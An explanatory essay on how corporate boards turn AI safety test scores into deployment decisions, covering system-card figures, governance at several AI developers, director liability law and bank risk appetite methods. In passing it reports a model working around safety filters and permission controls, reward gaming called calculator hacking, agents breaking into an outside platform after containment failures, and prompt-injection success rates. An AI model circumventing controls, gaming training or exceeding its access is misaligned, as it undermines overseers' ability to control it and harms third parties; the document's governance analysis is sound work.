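# How corporate boards turn AI safety scores into deployment decisions

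## What AI safety scores are and how they reach a board

An AI safety score is a number that summarises how an AI system did on a safety test. Testers run a set of prompts or conversations through the system, and people or another AI model mark each result as acceptable or not. The score is usually the share of results that failed or passed. Companies use these scores when making a deployment decision, which is the choice to release a system, release it with restrictions, delay it, refuse to release it, or withdraw it.

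In a large company, the people who test an AI model rarely decide alone whether to deploy it. Directors answer for the company's biggest risks, and many boards have a risk committee that examines those risks more closely than the full board can. A test result passes through several departments before it reaches directors, and by then it may be summarized in one line. Most of what outsiders know about the scores comes from system cards, the safety reports that AI developers publish with new models. Much less is public about how directors use the scores.

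### Five kinds of score

The simplest score is the harmful-output rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, reports the opposite figure, the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly. The testers sent single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts), the harmless share was 94.67%. On the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety guidance, it was 99.53%. The same model therefore had a harmful-output rate of 5.33% in one setting and 0.47% in the other, so a single quoted rate applies only to the setting in which it was measured.

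An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that work. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to get the agent to obey it. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker on this benchmark had a 0.1% chance of getting through to Fable 5.1 with one try and a 1.0% chance with fifteen. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and tested it on the same 40, with 200 tries at each. That attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, or 12.80% when Anthropic turned on a layer that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions. Anthropic reasonably considers this second test far more favorable to the attacker than real conditions. Still, all of these are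 valid attack success rates for the same product, and they range from 0.1% to 56.87%.

Some organisations convert the percentage into a benchmark grade. The industry consortium MLCommons runs the AILuminate benchmark, which has 12,000 private test prompts per language and five grades from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines "Good" as between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two best performers among small, openly available models. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, fewer than 0.1% violating responses. The test uses single artificial prompts rather than longer conversations, and MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* supports this warning. Several leading models had earned "Good" or "Very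 Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to talk it out of its safety rules.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is a bad sign. These tests measure whether a model could help someone do something catastrophic, such as build a biological weapon, and testers often run them on a version of the model without its usual refusals. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies, and it met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic increasingly doubts that this test is a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work in a living system, and intends to drop it.

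The last kind of score, the incident rate in use, comes from monitoring the system as it works, so it counts only the incidents the monitoring catches. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

### Why a score is not a risk estimate

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk estimate might therefore give the chance that criminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage within a year, whereas none of the five scores estimates both the likelihood and the severity of a harm.

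To turn the 5.33% above into a risk, someone would have to know how often real users send such requests, how many of the bad answers other safeguards would stop, how many of the rest would reach a person willing and able to act on them, and what would happen then. The test measures none of this. Its failure rate often can't even be used to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because testers choose hard cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of test conversations built around cases that existing models were handling badly, and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

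*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared results from OpenAI's own hard prompts with what happened after several releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. An alternative method, which has the new model write the next reply in recent real conversations, was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

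That is a large improvement, but some predictions were still far off. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of what they call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training process, and observed 35.2. Even a perfect forecast would have covered only half of a risk estimate, because frequency doesn't measure severity.

Dangerous-capability results show what a skilled user could do with a model. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats capabilities as an indirect proxy for risk because the way people use a system after release can change its effects. Incident rates come closest to measuring the actual likelihood of harm, but most of the evidence arrives after the release decision.

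The scores still have some use. Direct estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues concede, which is one reason companies have tended to set their release thresholds in terms of capabilities. But someone between the testing team and the board has to judge how much risk a score implies, and companies need to know who that is.

### The route from the test to the board

Companies discuss AI safety scores using terms from ordinary risk management. A board's risk appetite is the kinds and amount of risk it is willing to take to pursue the company's aims. A limit is a preset value or condition that management may not pass without approval from a named higher authority. A key risk indicator is a measure that managers report regularly because it should change before losses occur. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests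 a model's performance on specific tasks as one such indicator, so a safety score can also serve as one.

The three lines model divides duties among the managers who handle a risk day to day (the first line), specialists such as risk and compliance teams who oversee them (the second), and internal audit (the third). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model and revised it again in its *Statements of Position* (2026). Under the 2020 version, internal audit reports directly to the board or its audit committee, according to GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the model to AI companies, where it is often unclear whether the engineers or the legal department are responsible for a risk, and argues that the model could help directors oversee management.

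Companies seldom publish their board papers, so researchers have to use models and proposals like these to infer how scores reach a board. Anthropic's card can illustrate what information is lost along the way, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic's directors saw.

The testing team starts with whole conversations, and a grader marks each one pass or fail. These marks don't show how serious each failure was. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, so responses that add this sort of procedural detail can count as failures even when they discourage drug use. In the final percentage, such a failure counts the same as an answer that gave the user everything they asked for.

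The results then go to the risk owner, whom Campos and colleagues define as the person responsible for managing a particular risk. In the first line this may well be the head of the product, who also wants it launched. The risk owner receives results by category but tends to pass on an overall figure. Fable 5.1's harmless share on the programming interface was almost two percentage points below that of Anthropic's previous release, and most of the gap came from a single area, illegal substances. The overall figure makes this look like a slight decline everywhere, which a manager would handle quite differently from a decline concentrated in one area.

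The second line then compares the figure with the limit. At a bank this may involve both a compliance team and a validation team, which assesses whether a model or a test works as intended and what its limitations are. They often report a status of green, amber or red. This format is likely to leave out doubts about the test, because none of the colours means that a result is inconclusive. When Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run a political influence campaign, the model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

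Internal auditors work outside this chain. They check whether everyone in it did their job and report to the board separately. It is useful for them to confirm that a team ran the agreed test in the agreed way, but that finding is about the procedure. A hurried director can easily mistake it for a finding about the AI system, and so think that one test result has two independent confirmations when it has none.

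The risk committee ends up reading a short summary. System cards give a rough idea of how much a summary leaves out, because they contain both the long and short versions. Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long, and its executive summary is about four. The summary includes plenty of unflattering results, such as the decline on harmful requests, though it doesn't give the percentage. On prompt injection, it calls the model Anthropic's most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, the one with the 0.1% figure, but omits the 56.87%. It also omits the card's caveat that Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. Somebody has to leave things out, because a committee cannot read a thousand transcripts. The most important omissions are those a director cannot detect from reading the summary, and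 gaps in the testing are among the most serious of these.

### Developers and deployers

The same percentage means different things to a company that develops a general model and to one that deploys a model for a single task. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI cannot list everything its customers will do with a model, so it tests broadly, by policy area and language. Its release decision affects every product that others build with the model. A deployer knows the task and the customers, can often forecast the number of conversations, and can write tests around its own procedures. But it usually did not train the model and knows little about how the developer trained it.

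*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank, a deployer of this kind, screens the AI agents that help its customers in Brazil with payment cards. Simulated customers talk to a candidate version of the agent. When the agent tries to look something up or change an order, the simulator invents a plausible reply, so no real account is involved. A version that meets a criterion fixed in advance may go on to a live trial with real customers. The team ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations when it was looking for a new AI model to run the agent. Simulated and real scores correlated highly across four versions already in service, though that is a small sample. The checks mostly concern good service, such as whether the agent verified what the customer had told it or passed a case to a human needlessly, so a bank worried about fraudsters would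 also need hostile tests.

A company deploying a model cannot simply take the model's safety scores from the developer's system card. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% in one setting and 99.53% in another with different instructions, and every deployer writes its own instructions. Each deployer also connects the model to its own systems, which no developer has tested.

### The bank assistant

Suppose a bank wants to put an AI assistant in its app to answer customers' questions. Before launch, its testers hold 1,000 conversations in which they try to make the assistant do something harmful, such as disclose another customer's details. Three of the conversations end in harmful output, so the safety score is 0.3%. The bank's limit for this test is 0.5%. The bank expects the assistant to handle 2 million conversations a year.

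The line in the risk committee's papers might read "Customer assistant: 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%, green". It omits that the score came from 3 failures in 1,000 conversations, so a director cannot judge the sampling error, which is how far the result might have differed with another thousand conversations. It also omits that the testers were hostile. Most of the 2 million conversations will come from people asking about a card or a payment, and the test did not include any of those. The line also does not describe the three failures. In one of them the assistant might have disclosed a customer's full account history, or only the name of a branch.

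## Deciding who may approve a deployment

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company's business but leaves most decisions to executives. AI developers have published some of their rules about which release decisions involve directors. If the rules require a committee's approval, a model can't be released until the committee has met and agreed, but if they only let the committee stop a release, the model goes out unless someone on the committee spots a problem in time.

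### Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) normally gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the catastrophic risks of its models and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They approve the report before sending it, with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

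The one exception concerns marginal risk, the risk a company's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could help people make a biological weapon, but that rival models already gave the same help. It might argue that releasing the model would make the world little more dangerous. If an argument like this plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the argument is only part of the justification, and Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, the executives can still decide alone, but the company must add an analysis to the report covering how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

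The policy does not say how to tell a major role from a partial one. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and is also one of the two people who would lose the power to decide alone. The officer therefore presumably judges whether the two have lost that power. Directors and trustees could disagree when they read the report, but by then the decision has been made and the company may have acted on it.

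Most releases also fall between two Risk Reports. The officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. But the duty to notify directors applies to Risk Reports, not to each release. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't specify who approves an ordinary harmful-output rate, such as the 5.33% for Fable 5.1.

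The board's firmest power under the policy is over the policy itself, which Anthropic can change only with the board's approval, after consulting the LTBT. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations. In October 2024 Anthropic moved away from having directors approve evaluations in advance, saying its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. The same difficulty applies to any board that tries to supervise the tests directly.

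The LTBT has more say over who checks Anthropic's work. Anthropic chooses the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but it must consult the board and get the LTBT's approval. The LTBT gained this power only in April 2026, along with the right to request an external review and to receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). Unless the LTBT requests one, a review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so under the present timetable they deliver their findings after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to hold the review before the board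 reads the report.

None of this lets the LTBT veto an ordinary release. Its greatest power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned stock-market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It could replace directors who ignored a danger, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than a model launch.

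Anthropic's trust may choose a majority of the board, but its choices have not always held a majority of the occupied seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, including four for the trust to fill, one of which was vacant. The trust's choices therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. Later that month, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported a new trustee and expected the company's stock market listing to put increasing pressure on the whole structure. After the listing, the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not on the trust's own directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust,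 which in his view looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot fully check how secure the trustees' powers are.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gives directors a more direct part in releases. According to OpenAI (2025), its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees major releases and can delay one until it is satisfied. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior management would brief the committee on the evaluations for each major release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was initially a member but left the committee that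 year.

The committee's present powers come from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. In return, the attorneys general did not object to OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, while its original nonprofit kept control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the nonprofit, outside the company whose models it oversees. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model scores within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

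The memorandum also requires directors deciding safety and security questions to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the attorney general has no vote on releases.

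It is still unclear whether each major model needs the committee's consent or whether the committee can only step in. The term "approval right" suggests that consent is needed, but under the memorandum the right is to be consistent with earlier practice, and Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The contract would presumably settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security matters.

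At least some evidence suggests that the committee intervenes in releases. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether it had ever held one up. In 2026 he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is better evidence than a written policy, though the public does not know why the committee asked for the delays or how long they lasted.

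Not For Private Gain is more worried about whether the committee gets the information it needs. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If nobody did, their power to halt a model would have been useless.

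The committee is also only partly independent, because most of the nonprofit's directors sit on the company's board as well. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI had a year to comply and did so about six weeks early, in September 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Two of the 11 directors now serve only the nonprofit, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical campaign. The other nine have the difficult task of weighing investors' interests in one meeting and ignoring them in another.

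Christiano, who also joined the SSC, probably already has the risks in mind. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have left release decisions to management. When a model reaches one of the capability thresholds in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. The framework gives three company councils as examples of governance bodies, all made up of Google or Google DeepMind staff.

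Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. They receive the results of capability tests from before and after the company added safeguards, and a recommendation that must include, among other things, an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Delegation is understandable in a company with so many products, but the person who approves a model may then be several levels below the board.

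### Choosing where the power should sit

Requiring the full board's approval gives the decision to the people who are legally responsible for the company. Most directors, however, have other jobs, meet a few times a year and cannot judge a virology test themselves. If they had to approve every model, they would probably end up accepting whatever management recommended. Anthropic's decision to require board approval for arguments from marginal risk still makes sense, because whether other companies' carelessness can justify a release is a question about the company's purpose, which directors are at least as well placed as engineers to answer.

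A board committee can include an expert or two and meet at short notice. OpenAI's experience suggests that it can also slow a release. But it depends on management for information, so having its own staff matters a great deal. Part-time directors with two analysts of their own could ask for the transcripts behind a score and have the analysts read them.

If executives approve deployments and tell the board afterwards, decisions are quick and made by people who understand the model, but those people are also under the most pressure to ship it. Telling the board afterwards still has some value, because the board can respond to a bad decision by ordering the company to withdraw the model. The company can do this while the model runs on its own computers, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone may then have a copy. A company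 that releases weights therefore has a much stronger reason to involve directors beforehand.

An outside veto would take the decision away from everyone who profits from the launch. The four companies' published rules give no outside organisation a routine veto. The LTBT and the SSC come nearest, but both belong to structures that the companies' founders or directors helped to design. A fully external body would need deep access to confidential work, and it might refuse too readily because it would lose nothing from a delay. If the company chose and paid the body, it might approve too readily instead.

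Outsiders are beginning to get more access to AI companies, though not the power to veto a deployment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four research organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Assessors like these could still give directors an account of the tests from people who don't work for the chief executive, which most directors now lack.

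Requiring the full board to approve each version of the bank's customer assistant would be excessive. The board could approve the 0.5% limit once and let an executive committee launch any version that stays within it. A version scoring 0.7% would need an exception, which is a recorded decision to launch despite exceeding the limit. Only the board's risk committee could grant one. Directors would then spend their time on the cases that the limit doesn't settle. This arrangement assumes that directors see the true score and that the required approvals took place.

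### The GPT-4 safety board case

OpenAI's directors had reason to doubt both assumptions in 2022. At the time, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new uses of OpenAI's models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. In that account, Altman told OpenAI's board that winter that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't mention that Microsoft had run a trial of GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval.

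In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Toner explained the dismissal in a 2024 podcast, alleging that Altman had often given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, so that it was "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*).

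OpenAI disputes the importance of this. Bret Taylor, who chairs the present board, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter. In a statement in Fortune (2024), the company said an independent review had found that the directors did not dismiss Altman over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. If the review was right, the GPT-4 approvals were not why Altman lost his job, but the directors may still have been misinformed.

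The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit covered some of the same issues. Altman defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified about the Deployment Safety Board. She said that the model in question had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology grew more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

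The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary, Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, so the verdict does not establish how many GPT-4 features the joint committee had approved.

On Hagey's account, stronger formal powers would not have helped the directors much, because they believed a safety committee had already approved the features and so had no reason to block them. They lacked the committee's own record. With a list of its decisions sent straight to the board, they could have found the discrepancy in minutes, and internal auditors could have checked the list too. Anthropic partly meets this need by sending its directors the underlying report and the internal criticism, and Kolter's right to OpenAI's board papers also helps. Management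 still prepares most of what Kolter and Anthropic's directors read.

### What the law expects of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts largely determine their directors' legal duties. The duty of oversight goes back to the *Caremark* decision of 1996, which concerned a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. Later decisions settled that directors can breach this duty either by failing to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, or by knowingly ignoring what such a system shows them. An honest misjudgement is not a breach, because a court must find bad faith, and stockholders who sue on this ground usually lose.

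Stockholders who sue directors for poor oversight can survive a motion to dismiss, as one did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The stockholder alleged that managers had seen positive tests for listeria for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell answered that it had followed the food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for such a company and directors had to try in good faith to monitor it themselves. The court allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

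A second case from 2019 is more relevant to safety scores. The directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, received reports on how many patients had responded to its most promising cancer drug. The trial's rules counted a patient only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk, but management's figures included unconfirmed responses. The stockholders alleged that the directors knew the rules, could see that the figures broke them and did nothing. Delaware's Court of Chancery let that claim proceed too. An AI company's directors might be in a similar position if they approved one method of calculating a safety score and then accepted a score that their own papers showed had been calculated differently.

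These cases apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy has limits. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages, because judging business risk is directors' job. Oversight claims have done better when the company was breaking the law. Not For Private Gain notes that under a California law, SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow its own published *Frontier Governance Framework*. Breaching a safety commitment could therefore also break the law, and a director who saw the breach in the board papers and did nothing would be more exposed to liability.

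A board that receives safety scores needs only a regular time to discuss them, a rule about which bad results must reach it, and minutes recording what it did about them. The duty does not require directors to choose a particular limit or understand sampling error. Where a risk is central to the business, *Marchand* largely prevents directors from avoiding responsibility by asking for less information. Safety is surely central for a company that builds frontier models, but a bank's directors could more plausibly treat one chatbot as a minor matter.

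OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no stockholders to sue on its behalf, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general.

### How many boards oversee AI

Data from 2025 suggest that boards were quickly taking formal responsibility for AI. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), from the accounting firm EY's Center for Board Matters, examined the public filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. It found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16% a year earlier. The share that had assigned AI oversight to a particular board committee rose from 11% to 40%.

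Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries for *Governance of AI* (2025). Of these, 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey, and 66% said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. People who answer a survey on AI governance are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, so the true figures may be higher.

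Neither count shows what directors see. EY's figures come from what companies chose to disclose, and a company can truthfully say that a committee oversees AI even if that committee has never looked at a test result.

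## Writing a risk appetite statement that covers AI

A board that has taken responsibility for AI still has to tell managers how much risk they may take with it. Banks do this in a written risk appetite statement. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have published a lot of advice on drafting these statements and have found many faults in the results. Both the advice and the criticism are useful to a board that wants to add AI to its statement.

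### From a sentence to a limit

The usual method comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20. The method starts with risk capacity, the most risk a bank could take before it ran short of capital or failed in its obligations to customers and others. The risk appetite of the bank's board has to fit within that capacity. Managers then divide the appetite among the bank's businesses as limits.

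The method is easiest to follow for lending. Suppose a bank's directors are willing to lose up to £200 million a year on bad loans. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer might allot £120 million of that to mortgages, £50 million to credit cards and £30 million to small businesses. The head of mortgages turns the £120 million into rules that staff can follow, such as the largest loan a customer can have on a given income. Because every limit is in pounds, the bank can add up its actual losses and compare them with the board's figure. If the card business wants to lend more, the bank can also move £10 million of the mortgage allotment to it without changing the total.

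Loan losses appear long after the decisions that caused them, so the bank also watches key risk indicators, such as the share of card customers who have just missed a payment. Many banks mark two levels on each indicator. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019), the corporate regulator's review of seven large Australian financial companies, describes one company that did this well. The company reported an "early warning" as amber, which required managers and directors to discuss the risk, and an "intervention" as red, which required them to act to bring the risk back within appetite. Only two of the seven companies had any measure of whether they were approaching their appetite for compliance risk, the risk of penalties or losses from breaking laws and rules.

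An amber or red light has little effect unless a specific person has to respond to it. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the head of a business line is accountable for its risk limits and must promptly report breaches to the chief risk officer. The chief risk officer must report a material breach to the chief executive and the board if it could cause the whole bank to exceed its risk appetite.

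The principles also call for the board to approve the statement, because directors who approve one tend to understand it better than directors who "receive" or "note" it. But approval does not guarantee understanding. All seven Australian companies had a board-approved statement, yet ASIC found directors at two of them who could not explain the measures for compliance risk or understood them inconsistently.

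### Why operational risk is harder

Most of what can go wrong with a bank's AI assistant is operational risk, which the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) defines as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems", or from external events. The Committee, which sets international standards for banks, includes legal risk in the definition but excludes damage to reputation. Much as it does for lending, it asks for a statement that the board approves, limits that agree with the statement, and reports that list every breach.

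Banks have found this difficult. For the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), 60 of the world's most important banks rated their own progress, and many reported that it was harder to set an appetite for operational risk than for credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) or market risk (prices moving against the bank). Risk appetite was among the four principles they had implemented least thoroughly, and they gave key risk indicators the lowest marks of any operational-risk tool. Supervisors did not visit the banks to check the answers, so practice may well have been worse.

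The banks blamed the nature of operational risk and the fact that it is everywhere. A lender with a million borrowers sees thousands of defaults a year, and market prices change every day, so banks have plenty of data on credit and market risk. Operational losses come mostly from small mistakes, with an occasional disaster. Barings, a British bank more than two centuries old, collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses, and its earlier record of clerical errors would not have shown how large those losses could be. A bank's loss on a loan is also capped at the balance, while there is no such cap on the losses that a trader or a computer program with access to the bank's systems can cause.

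The records are also poor. Some banks in the 2014 review recorded only losses above a minimum such as $10,000. Only a few collected and analysed every kind of event, including near misses, and many struggled to ensure their data were complete. Banks that put a number in their appetite statements commonly used operational losses as a percentage of revenue. That figure is easy to calculate, but it covers only past losses, so a bank could be well within its limit the day before its worst loss.

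The review led the Committee to revise its principles in 2021, according to the FSI's *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023). One tool the Basel Committee now describes is scenario analysis, in which managers and specialists meet to imagine rare, severe events and estimate what each would cost. For the assistant, they might imagine that the developer changes the underlying model overnight and the assistant starts quoting the wrong interest rate to every customer. These exercises can cover events that have never happened and so don't appear in a loss record. The Committee accepts that they are subjective and wants independent reviewers to check them.

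### The failure of banks' own models

Banks had already tried to solve the problem with mathematics. In 2006 the Basel Committee introduced an approach that let a bank calculate its capital for operational risk with its own model, if its regulator approved, as JD Supra explains. The capital was meant to cover the bank's operational losses in all but one year in a thousand, a confidence level of 99.9%. Typically a bank fitted one curve to how often losses occurred and another to how large they were. It then simulated many thousands of years by drawing losses from the two curves, and took the annual loss that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeded.

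A bank with ten years of data has about a 1% chance of having recorded a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. Even if 60 identical, independent banks pooled ten years of data each, there would be a 55% chance that the pool contained no such loss. Any estimate of that loss therefore depends on the shape of the curve beyond the largest recorded losses.

Estimates of rare losses depend heavily on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. Suppose a bank loses more than £10 million about one year in ten. If the chance of a loss above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, the bank should expect a loss of more than £1 billion about one year in a thousand. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square of the size, the figure is £100 million. Ten years of records will contain about one loss above £10 million, which is far too few to tell which pattern holds.

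The Basel Committee (2016) proposed to stop letting banks use their own models to set capital requirements for operational risk. It judged the approach "unduly complex" and said that capital requirements varied too much between banks and left some with too little capital. The Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that banks modelled the risk in so many ways that their results were hard to compare, which had eroded confidence in their capital ratios. In 2017 the Committee confirmed the decision and replaced the models with a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. The formula is much cruder, but it gives the same result for any two banks with the same accounts and losses.

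These models set capital requirements, and banks benefit from low requirements, so the models' failure doesn't prove that modelling is useless for managing operational risk. But it is a good reason to distrust an AI risk appetite statement such as "we are 99.9% confident that AI will cost us less than £10 million this year". Banks have only a few years of experience with AI assistants, and the AI models behind them change every few months.

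AI is easier to test than other operational risks. A bank can run a thousand conversations with its assistant in an afternoon and measure how often a common failure occurs under test conditions, whereas it can't stage a thousand frauds by its own traders to see how many it catches. Testing helps much less with estimating the cost of the worst failure, which was also the hardest to estimate with the capital models.

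A board also can't set one total limit for AI failures and divide it among systems, as it can with loan losses. If the assistant produces harmful output in 0.3% of hostile tests and a fraud detector misses 4% of frauds, the sum of the two percentages is meaningless. The board has to set a limit for each system, or for each group of systems whose failures would do similar damage.

### Zero tolerance

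Many boards prefer to state that they have zero appetite for risk. Some of the Australian companies had statements such as "we comply with all laws" or "full regulatory compliance is required". ASIC found that several companies' stated appetites did not match what their boards tolerated, and that some of these companies had promised full compliance.

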